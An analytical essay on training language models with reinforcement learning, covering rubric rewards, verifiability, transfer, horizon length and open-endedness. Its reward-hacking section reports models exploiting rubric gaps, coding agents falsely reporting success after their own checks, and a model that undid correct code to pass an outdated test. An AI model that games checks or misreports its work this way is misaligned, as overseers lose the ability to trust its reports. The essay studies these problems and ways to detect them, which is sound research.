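Jin and colleagues built an app with one fault to show how the reward is calculated. The app counts a question as answered only when the player gets it right, so a player with three right answers out of ten sees an accuracy of 100%. The judge should mark the accuracy item as a major error in a rule, which carries a penalty of 0.12. The reward is then 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.12), or 0.904. A reward that required passing all 17 items would give this app zero, the same as a blank page.

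The score looks more exact than the judgment behind it. The judge never runs the app, so it has to infer from the code what clicking a button would do. The penalties also depend on how the language model classified each item. The model classified "display five random playing cards" as a rule, but could have classified it as a core part of the app, so the penalty on that item for leaving out the cards is 0.25 instead of 0.35.

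### Partial credit

Requiring all 17 items makes success rare, and when no attempt in a group succeeds, the weights don't change. Jin and colleagues compared an all-or-nothing reward with one that gives partial credit. Before reinforcement learning, their model passed 26.85% of the tasks in MiniAppBench, a benchmark for interactive web pages. Training with the all-or-nothing reward left it at 27.00%, while training with partial credit raised it to 33.00%. They chose the 3,626 training requests partly because the model's attempts at them varied in quality, which probably favoured partial credit, but the all-or-nothing reward still produced almost no gain.

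The judge's report gives a score and quotes the faulty code. When an attempt scored below its group's average, the training program gave the tokens in the quoted passages three times the usual weight and related code 1.5 times. In above-average attempts, it slightly favoured the code outside those passages. These adjustments raised the pass rate to 41.25%. When the researchers penalised faulty passages in every attempt, the pass rate was only 37.00%, perhaps because the penalty worked against attempts that were better overall. In one category, apps that serve as tools, the pass rate fell from about 32% before training to 24% after the full training.

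Rubrics can also score work that spans several programs. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 requests, each paired with a rubric, that required an agent to use tools such as calendars, email and customer databases. Another model judged each attempt, and the reward was the share of essential rubric items the attempt passed. On a separate benchmark, MCP Atlas, the share of tasks on which the agent scored at least 0.5 rose from 15.8% to 31.9%, and the share on which it scored at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%.

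One of their sample attempts shows both the use and the limits of partial credit. The agent was asked for three figures about billing complaints. It took sensible steps to find who had commented on a ticket and when that person last logged in. It then looked for customer satisfaction data in a tool for share prices, and its final answer wrongly reported a 100% fall in complaints. Partial credit can reinforce the useful steps in such an attempt, but an employer would have no use for the answer. The 0.5 threshold therefore measures progress more than reliable work.

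Surge AI, which sells training environments, reports that partial credit made many more training tasks usable. With a pass/fail reward, its model scored above zero within four attempts on only 16.8% of the tasks. When the reward was the fraction of requirements met, it did so on 82.7%.

### Reward hacking

A looser definition of success gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. For example, one item in the poker rubric requires a chart "showing odds for each rank" but doesn't require the odds to be correct, so a judge who applied it literally would pass a chart of invented figures.

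A model can learn to exploit a gap in the rubric without any intention to cheat. Suppose seven of eight attempts do honest work and earn 0.6 each, while one finds a gap by chance and earns 1. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.132, so the attempt that used the gap has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. Training therefore makes the shortcut more likely and honest work less likely. The shortcut then appears in more groups, and the process repeats until nearly every attempt uses it.

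Turing measured one such gap in an analysis of coding agents on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 3. In 65.4% of failed attempts, the agent ran its own checks, concluded that they had passed and reported success. Agents ran checks about equally often when they failed (76.8%) and when they succeeded (76.4%). A developer who used the agents' own checks as the reward would have rewarded nearly two-thirds of the failures. These agents weren't learning from the checks, so the figure doesn't show how much agents trained on them would learn to exploit them.

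Developers can make gaps harder to find by hiding the grader. In the version of ThinkingBox that Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes, the agent can call tools and send messages, but the grading code stays inside the environment. Developers can also look for gaps and fix them. In the process that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, one agent builds a training task, several others attempt it, and an inspecting agent reads their attempts for errors and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes any problems, and then the task is inspected again.

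Testing a model on new tasks from its training environment may not expose reward hacking, because those tasks share the same grader and the same gaps. Surge AI makes this point and recommends testing on outside benchmarks. Jin and colleagues' result holds up fairly well by that standard, since the model also improved on benchmarks that had separate scoring rules.

### Verifiable and repeatable tasks

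Because these methods succeeded, modern versions of the claim no longer require a correct output for every input. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable task that has all five.

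Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties tend not to become popular. The record therefore includes few hard-to-verify tasks and is only weak evidence of how AI performs on them.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly writes that older software automated what people could specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. For a model to practise a task, he writes, it needs an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts and scores each one automatically. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills generalise. Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that developers also build more environments for verifiable fields. Part of the rapid progress in these fields may therefore reflect developers' effort.

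Patel points out that a task can be easy to verify but hard to repeat, a distinction that Karpathy's term doesn't make. He says a task has "grindability" if developers can run many attempts at it in parallel, from an identical starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. He uses this idea to explain why agents that operate a computer through its screen have improved more slowly than agents that write code. Anyone can check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, but a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them.

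Patel gives two other possible reasons. Models see much less good visual material than text during pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of a model's context. Slow progress is consistent with all three explanations, but only his own implies that progress should speed up once developers have accurate copies of common websites and applications.

### Four tasks compared

| Task | Can people verify success? | Can a model repeat it? |
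|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Mostly, with tests | Yes, in identical copies |
| Buying something online | Yes | On a copy of the shop, but not on the live site |
| Winning a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Running a profitable business | Yes, after years | No |

Coding fits every version of the theory. Developers put a program with a missing feature into a container (an isolated software environment) and start as many identical copies as they can afford. Tests then score the model's attempt in each copy. But tests miss some qualities, such as whether colleagues will find the code easy to change, and these are no more verifiable than the quality of an essay.

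Developers can sometimes make a task repeatable by simulating it, as with online shopping. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a fictional seller of computer parts with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and company policies. An agent handles support requests with 23 tools. During training, it attempted each task 16 times, using a separate container for each attempt. The simulation covers the seller's side, but the same approach works for the buyer's. Patel agrees that such copies can be built, but considers the work slow and laborious for now. He expects computer use to improve greatly once AI systems can write the copies.

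Software can even stand in for the people involved. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes ThinkingBox, where a language model plays the customer. This model has no tools and can't see the checks, and the researchers use the same simulated customer for every agent they test. How well this prepares an agent for real customers depends on how closely the simulation resembles them.

A court case has a clear result, but nobody can run it again with one argument changed. The verdict also depends on the judge, the facts and the other side. If a new approach raised the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, it would take roughly 1,600 cases with each approach to detect the improvement under the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm). Developers could train on parts of the work, for instance by scoring written arguments with a rubric. They could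 also have a model play the judge, but the agent would then learn what persuades that model, which may not persuade a real court.

Running a business is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a task can be trained whenever its result can be verified. Accountants already calculate profit, and everyone agrees that more is better. But profit takes time to appear, and the market has changed by then. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that failures in real settings are expensive. As with the court case, developers can train an agent on parts of the job, such as customer support. But deciding which business to start, and when to abandon a plan, depends on consequences that no current simulator reproduces.

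### The bet on transfer

If developers can't let a model practise running a business, it has to learn how by practising other tasks. Patel says the laboratories' main research bet is that a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general skills, such as making plans and recovering from mistakes. DeepSeek, for example, has agents build new environments from the failures that its employees report. Pretraining is a precedent for the idea, because learning to predict varied text gave models abilities that nobody had specified.

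Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) provide the most interesting evidence for the bet in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained a Qwen model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, rose by 5.8 percentage points. They attribute the gain to better habits, such as keeping the original goal in view and checking the result.

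In a programming task described by Surge AI, where the researchers work, the original model wrote a parser that correctly preserved certain characters, then undid this to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model recognised that the test was out of date. In an office task, the original model mistook a partial list of 44 books for a whole catalogue, whereas the trained model compared two views of the data before relying on either. Surge AI bases its explanation on overall statistics and a manual review of dozens of paired attempts, and presents it as an interpretation of the model's behaviour, not a finding about its internals. The explanation is plausible, since the trained model also ran tests earlier and more often.

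Other experiments suggest that training helps less on tasks that are less like the training tasks. Surge AI's earlier training run raised scores by 17.3 points on new tasks from its own collection, but by 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three outside benchmarks. The largest outside gain was on Toolathlon, which shares its name with the training collection. Training in the simulated computer-parts shop raised success there by 11.4 points, from 25.4% to 36.8%, and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. The largest of those outside gains was in retail customer service, the benchmark most similar to the training. Surge AI ran all these experiments and sells such environments, so independent replication would be valuable.

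In several studies, models improved on tasks outside their training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports substantial gains on three outside benchmarks for tool use after reinforcement learning on artificially generated tasks alone. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models got better at using a virtual computer after training on data that contained no agent tasks. Jin and colleagues' web-app training also brought small gains on other tasks, ranging from 0.3 points on competition mathematics to 2.2 on code editing.

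The experiments are also much smaller in scale than the bet. Ritchie and colleagues used 363 tasks, and Mehta and colleagues used 1,000 in a single fictional company. Training on thousands of environments might produce broader transfer, or the same gains might shrink as the tasks become less familiar. The outside benchmarks are all automatically scored computer tasks, so they provide no direct evidence about courtrooms or businesses.

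Some evidence counts against easy transfer even between computer tasks. Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* describes models that reason carefully in text but start to guess when they have to click, scroll and fill in forms, and concludes that they need training in reasoning while they interact. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Pixels to Digital Agents* that agents with superhuman scores in one environment can fail badly after minor changes to it. However, that literature includes many agents that learned from scratch, without the broad knowledge that pretraining provides.

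Patel's own doubt rests partly on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it is used on long ones. Patel infers that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, though he concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about the amount of text a model handles at once, which is related to the length of a task but not the same. Patel says it is an open, empirical question whether the bet will succeed.

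## The compute and data needed for long tasks in the world

Developers rely on transfer from short tasks partly because training directly on long ones takes so much computation. An agent that works for a day before anyone checks the result uses far more computation per attempt than one that answers a question in a minute, but both are checked only once per attempt, at the end.

How much the extra length matters depends on what the agent has to learn. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which adds something to a final score, and luck adds the same amount of noise at every step. If a change improves just one step, the noise from all 100 obscures it, and detecting it takes 100 times as many attempts as it would if that step had its own score. Each attempt is also 100 times as long as practising the step alone, so the agent must take 10,000 times as many steps in total. A habit that helps a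 little at every step, such as rereading the instructions, is much easier to learn. Its benefits add up faster than the noise does, so detecting it takes a hundredth as many attempts as on a one-step task, and the total number of steps is the same.

### Effective horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built the wait for feedback into a forecast of how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, roughly a model that could speed up economic growth tenfold. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of the key quantity, the effective horizon length. It is the amount of data that a model must process, on average, to show whether a small change has made it better or worse. Slow consequences lengthen it, and so do noisy scores and rare events that matter a great deal. Her formula is

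$$\text{training operations} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of weights. Training needs KP^α data points, where K and α are constants from scaling experiments. Each data point lasts H subjective seconds, so doubling H doubles the compute needed for training.

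Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the formula to estimate the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 billion weights, 10^11 operations per second and an H of one hour. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion data points and 2 × 10^25 operations, which she estimated would cost $200 million. If feedback came every second, training would cost 1/3,600 as much.

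For transformative AI she assumed a model about the size of the human brain, and H was her biggest source of uncertainty.

| Cotra's case | Median H | Median training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | about 1 year | 10^38 |

She took the long case seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Animals acquired that ability through natural selection, which acted on whole lifetimes. Training might therefore need months or years of experience per data point to determine which of two models learns better.

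Cotra also gave reasons why H could be much shorter. Overseers can reward an action today because they know it will help later, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A long decision may consist of short reasoning steps that a model can learn separately. The part of a task that depends on distant feedback may also be very simple. In one of her examples, a robot must learn to control its many joints and then learn that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. If it needs a million one-step examples to learn to walk but only a hundred full-length ones to learn the direction, the average example is about two steps long.

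The effective horizon depends heavily on how the data is divided among timescales. Cotra considered ten timescales, each ten times as long as the one before, from a second to 32 years. If four-fifths of the data goes to the shortest timescale, four-fifths of the remainder to the next, and so on, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. With one-fifth at each step instead, it is 4.4 years.

### How the assumption has fared

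Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, is no longer plausible. It attributes most of the error to another part of her model, which assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates put the improvement at about 200%. According to the essay, keeping only the horizons of hours to days would barely change her dates.

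The essay also argues that progress has ruled out the short horizon, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses two lengths. The task lengths that the evaluation group METR publishes describe what a finished model can do, whereas H is how long it takes during training to measure whether a change helped. A model could learn from feedback every few seconds and still complete tasks that take hours.

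Recent models seem to have learned most of their skills in pretraining, from feedback on single tokens, which was one of the possibilities Cotra described. Her constants imply that a model with 100 billion weights needs about a trillion data points. If each data point were a million-token attempt at a task, generating them all would take about 2 × 10^29 operations. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations in total, about 400 times fewer. Yet OpenAI's o3, released earlier that year, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people an hour and a half. So training doesn't require every data point to be as long as the task, at least for tasks of this length.

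Programming is another reason to distinguish the length of a task from the wait for feedback. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on some programming tasks that would take a person years or decades. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and at 90% reliability the task length falls to hours or days. An agent can run tests throughout such tasks, so it doesn't have to work for years without feedback.

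Founding a company or leading a political campaign offers no such tests. As the AI Futures Project points out, a developer can't have a model practise these a billion times a day in a data centre. It adds that people handle long projects by dividing them into stages, and that a model that learned to do this might need few new skills to move from year-long projects to much longer ones. This is plausible, but success on long programming tasks is weak evidence for it, because tests already divide those tasks into stages.

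### A millionth as much information

Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information a model can gain from the same computation in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. The calculation has four steps:

1. It takes about 16 bits to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A model that is well into pretraining can already predict much of this, so each new token provides about 3 bits.
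2. A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit per attempt.
3. Reasoning models of o1's generation wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they gained less than 0.0001 bits per token.
4. On software tasks that take a person an hour or more, an attempt might run to a million tokens, which leaves less than 0.000001 bits per token.

Three bits is 3 million times a millionth of a bit, which Ord rounds to a factor of a million. He expects the gap to widen as tasks get longer. He cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model would learn very slowly if it got only one bit from each month-long project.

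The million-token figure is a guess. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, but that includes everything the model read, and Ord didn't know how much it typically wrote. One bit per attempt is the maximum, which a model gets only when it succeeds half the time.

Ord assumes that a token takes the same computing resources in both kinds of training. But a model can process existing text in parallel, while it must generate its own text one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. So on this point he probably understates the disadvantage of reinforcement learning.

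Ord's figures are also upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less. To check his figure for pretraining, he divides GPT-4's estimated storage capacity, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by its 10^13 training tokens and gets a matching 3 bits per token. This check gives only limited support, because a weight that takes up about 30 bits of storage needn't contain 30 bits of learned information.

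Ord concedes that bits differ in value, and he attributes the success of reinforcement learning to the great skill it builds in a narrow area. DeepMind hoped that practice on one Atari game would help its system with others, but such practice usually hindered it. In pretraining, by contrast, models picked up thousands of abilities that nobody had targeted. Ord predicts that fewer such abilities will appear as developers shift computing power to reinforcement learning. This prediction matters more for open-ended work than the factor of a million does, because open-ended work requires abilities that nobody chose to train.

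### What a bit is worth

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies to Ord and to Patel's similar calculation. It relies on a point Patel grants, that the few bits in a reward all concern the task, while most of the bits from pretraining don't. The essay reports that reinforcement learning often brings large gains within ten updates, which would be nearly impossible in pretraining.

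A run of 64,000 attempts provides at most 64,000 bits, about as many as pretraining gets from 21,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. But 20 bits are enough to single out one strategy from a million. If a pretrained model already contains a good strategy among many poor ones, a few thousand bits that help identify it can make a large difference.

The essay also gives a less convincing piece of evidence. It says that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than training it on a single reward, even though a loss on every token should provide far more information. This comparison doesn't show that a few relevant bits do better than many irrelevant ones. The model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain almost nothing new to it beyond the fact that the attempt succeeded. This kind of fine-tuning also usually discards the failures.

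The essay largely agrees with Ord about breadth. It says that reinforcement learning can't teach a language from scratch, and that it improves the rewarded tasks with little effect on others. Developers therefore add a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, often called mid-training, in which they train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. For an unfamiliar kind of work, someone has to produce those examples.

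Intermediate rewards only modestly increase the information from each attempt. A checklist of 17 separate pass/fail items provides at most 17 bits per attempt. A reward stored as a 32-bit number provides at most 32 bits, and Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Even with all 32 bits, a million-token attempt would provide about 94,000 times less information per token than pretraining.

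### What the scaling studies measured

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) responds to a companion essay in which Ord made a different estimate. Ord had compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more computation while answering, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Since the second gain is roughly half the first, Ord concluded that training would need 10,000 times more computation to match the first.

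Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the charts contain few points. The estimate is also sensitive to the slope. Calculating the slope from the rounded scores, rather than treating it as exactly half, gives about 4,300 instead of 10,000. Epoch AI also cites a newer training method with more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, though at a much smaller scale. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the slope would reduce 10,000 to 100.

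The reply doesn't dispute the factor of a million, but it reports a gain in token efficiency that could narrow the gap. To reach about 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. If training attempts shrink in the same way, each token yields more than eight times as much information as before. Tasks are also getting longer, so the net effect is unclear.

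The newer method comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They call it ScaleRL, and they modelled the success rate R after C units of computation as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1, and C_mid is 10,000 hours on a graphics processor. The model reaches 40% after 10,000 hours and 56% after 100,000, but another 900,000 hours raise it only to 59.6%.

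The study used over 400,000 processor hours. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that a larger model needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation to overtake one with 8 billion weights. This fits the view that a good starting model makes each reward more useful.

These results show that reinforcement learning can produce steady, predictable gains despite receiving so few bits. But Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so their curves don't test Ord's worry about breadth. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the levelling-off usually appears only with more computation than most researchers can afford. Before that point, a straight line in the logarithm of computation fits about as well as a curve that levels off. Both formulas predicted mathematics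 results reliably up to twice the computation used for the fit, and coding and planning results less reliably. A doubling is small compared with the factors of 100 or 10,000 in the dispute.

Developers' spending is indirect evidence that the returns on reinforcement learning are good. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that GPT-5 probably didn't start from a much better pretrained model, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from further reinforcement learning than from more pretraining.

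### When time runs out before computation

A made-up training run shows what long tasks cost when they take place entirely inside a data centre. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, makes 64 attempts at each, and allows a million tokens per attempt. The model uses 100 billion weights for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so the total is

$$1{,}000 \times 64 \times 10^{6} \times 2 \times 10^{11} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22}$$

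operations. That is about 39,000 times less than the estimate for Grok 4's training. Updating the weights on all those tokens would bring the total to about 5 × 10^22, and handling such long texts could multiply it several times more. A developer could still repeat the whole exercise hundreds of times for a small part of Grok 4's budget. A low yield of information per operation is affordable when operations are this plentiful.

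Suppose each attempt needs a month of real events, such as running a sales campaign and waiting for the orders. The computation can stay the same, since the agent may spend most of the month waiting, but 64,000 attempts would add up to about 5,300 years.

Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait, but each attempt needs its own real setting. If 64,000 companies agreed to take part, all the attempts could finish in a month, but the model would then learn from them only once. Reinforcement learning normally alternates between attempts and updates, and it works poorly for language models when the attempts come from an outdated version of the model. A developer who updated the model after every ten tasks would need 100 rounds. Even with 640 attempts running in parallel, that would take more than eight years, and the market would change during that time.

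Failures also have lasting effects. At a success rate of 50%, where a pass/fail reward is most informative, 32,000 of the attempts fail. A failed attempt in a simulator uses some electricity, but in the world someone may lose a customer, a shipment or a job because of it, and the developer can't restore the starting position for the next attempt.

Cotra recognized the problem with time, and her long-horizon case assumed that developers would run simulated worlds much faster than real time, so that several subjective years might pass in a few hours, and would use human interaction for only a tiny part of the data. She also noted that an agent may need to act only at the start of a task and then wait for the consequences, which saves computation but not calendar time. Without an adequate simulator, real time and irreversible consequences can therefore limit training long before computation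 does.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra in Asterisk. He says systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast AI can progress. Cotra asks whether practice on games, code and other simulated domains might teach a model to learn so well that it needs little experience of each real task.

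### Better learning algorithms

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) develops this possibility into a full argument. Its author accepts that current methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, but expects AI systems to invent better methods first. The argument has four stages:

1. Scaling continues until AI matches people at AI research.
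2. AI researchers then improve AI software at an accelerating pace inside data centres, which the author calls a software intelligence explosion.
3. They find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.
4. Companies collect examples of real jobs, and the new systems learn them quickly.

For the last stage, the author imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and surroundings for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience per occupation. The author guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

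The third stage is the weakest. People prove that efficient learning is possible, but that is little evidence of how hard it is to engineer. Forethought admits that it is unclear how much less data language models need now than they used to, and is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency. It therefore also counts on better in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new approaches. In 2020 Cotra thought it relatively unlikely that researchers could design a learning algorithm by hand with human-level efficiency, so she expected models to learn how to learn. Neither has a measured trend in learning efficiency to extrapolate from.

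The argument also depends on the new algorithm working outside the data centre. Forethought replies that algorithms transfer better than trained networks. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both, and the transformer, a network design invented for text, also works for images and robot control. These examples show that one algorithm can serve many purposes, but not that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero relied on a perfect simulator and an enormous number of games. The human brain is a much better example, since people learn physics and accounting with an organ that evolved for other purposes, but it is only one case.

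The author suggests reducing this risk by developing algorithms on some digital tasks and testing them on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or government computer systems. This would be a meaningful test of efficiency, but a poor test of how an algorithm handles consequences that take months to appear, unless the digital tasks include realistic delays.

The author concedes that shortages of good text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. Developers now rely largely on people to improve data quality, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. The author also concedes that once AI surpasses the best human experts, it will have to construct better examples itself, which is harder. The author expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because checking a difficult answer is often easier than producing one. That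 reason is strongest for code and mathematics and weakest for work whose results take a long time to appear or are disputed.

Coverage, meaning whether the data contains the relevant skills at all, is a problem at every stage. Because reinforcement learning still generalises fairly poorly, Forethought accepts that developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research before AI can automate it, which could cause a significant delay. When AI systems later invent new techniques, they will not have millions of human-written explanations and programs to learn from, as they did for the old ones. After the explosion, they will still lack data on most ordinary jobs, and companies may refuse to share it. The author would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion itself, but gives no calculation to support this judgement.

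Recordings of people at work would fill many of these gaps, but they don't show what would have happened if those people had acted differently. They are still enough for many jobs, because imitating a competent worker is most of the task. An agent that has to improve on existing practice, or deal with a situation that isn't in the recordings, must try something and wait for the result. A learner as efficient as a person might need only a handful of attempts where the made-up training run needed 64,000, but each would still take a month. People who learn to run companies face the same wait, so it would slow such a system's learning but not prevent it.

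## What "open-ended" means and whether such a world can be learned

An agent that waits a month for each result also needs the world to stay roughly the same in the meantime. This is one of several worries behind the statement that the real world is open-ended. The word has at least four senses, and each creates a different problem for training:

1. There is no fixed list of tasks. Nobody can write down beforehand everything the system will have to do.
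2. There is no fixed goal. People disagree about what counts as success, or find out only as they go along.
3. The world keeps changing, so an action that worked last year may fail this year.
4. The world is too large to represent. No system can store or calculate everything that affects the outcome.

| Activity | No fixed tasks | No fixed goal | Keeps changing | Too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
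| Chess | No | No | No | Yes |
| Running a household | Yes | Partly | Slowly | Yes |
| Trading in a stock market | No | No | Quickly | Yes |
| A scientific career | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), applies to a "small world", in which a person can list every state that matters and the consequence of every act in each state. He thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan this way. Yet AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person without listing every state, so a large number of states doesn't by itself put a problem beyond machine learning.

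A stock trader's tasks and goal are as clear as a chess player's, but trading is hard to learn because the market changes, partly in response to the traders themselves. Once enough of them exploit a pattern in prices, the pattern disappears. A household changes more slowly, but nobody can list its jobs in advance, and tidying that pleases one person may lose another's paperwork. Part of a scientist's job is choosing which question to study.

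Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, built on the fourth sense in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They hold that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent, so the agent must rely on approximations. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which this is true of any agent, whatever its capacity, because the agent is part of the environment. A large world can also look like a changing one to a small agent, because the agent keeps reaching parts of the world that its approximation left out.

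### Two formal definitions

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by its output. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as inventions or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer studies the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected loss on that prediction. The output is novel if

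$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad L(t,T')>L(t,T)$$

This means that a harder artifact to predict always comes along later. The output is learnable if

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad L(t',T)<L(t,T)$$

In other words, studying more of the series always improves the prediction. A system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

A television showing static fails the test because a viewer soon learns how often each kind of dot appears, and after that nothing new happens. One that switches at random between unrelated channels fails for the opposite reason, because earlier channels don't help a viewer predict the next.

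Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because, during training, it kept producing strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. But it only plays Go. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, was open-ended for about a month, until it stopped acquiring surprising new skills.

This definition doesn't quite fit the claim, which concerns the world an agent must act in. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, also object that an agent can go on producing new, learnable strategies without getting better at anything. They define open-endedness as a property of the environment, using the information an agent needs in order to reach a given reward ρ:

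$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and A is the agent's choice of action. The average reward for that action is r̄_θ(A), and I(θ; A) measures how much the choice depends on the unknown facts. The "bit-equivalent" B_ρ is therefore the least information about θ needed to earn an average reward of ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

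The definition covers bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. With eight machines, three bits are enough to identify the best one, so the agent soon has nothing useful left to learn. With infinitely many machines whose payoffs are unrelated, the useful information grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries, to at most 20 bits after a million.

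They also construct a bandit that passes. It has infinitely many switches, each with a hidden value, and the agent may turn on any finite number of them. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus some noise. The average value is −1, so turning on switches at random lowers the reward on average, but about 16% of switches have a positive value. The agent can therefore always improve by finding another switch with a positive value, which takes new information. A standard algorithm fails because infinitely many untested switches look promising and it tries to turn them all on. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a modified version keeps learning indefinitely.

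Go is open-ended under only one of the two definitions. If we treat each complete strategy as one action, Go has a finite number of actions, so it can't be open-ended in Zhu and Van Roy's sense, although no player would ever reach the limit. They also prove that an environment can be both open-ended and learnable. But in their environment the switches' values never change and the reward is always clear, so it is open-ended only because of its size.

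### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith believe that the real world defeats machine learning in a more fundamental way. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, in roughly the way that perpetual motion is physically impossible. Their argument about training runs as follows:

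1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, which operates among other complex systems.
2. Complex systems keep producing new behaviour.
3. So there is no stable distribution from which developers could draw adequate training examples.
4. So no trained model can cope with the world as people do.

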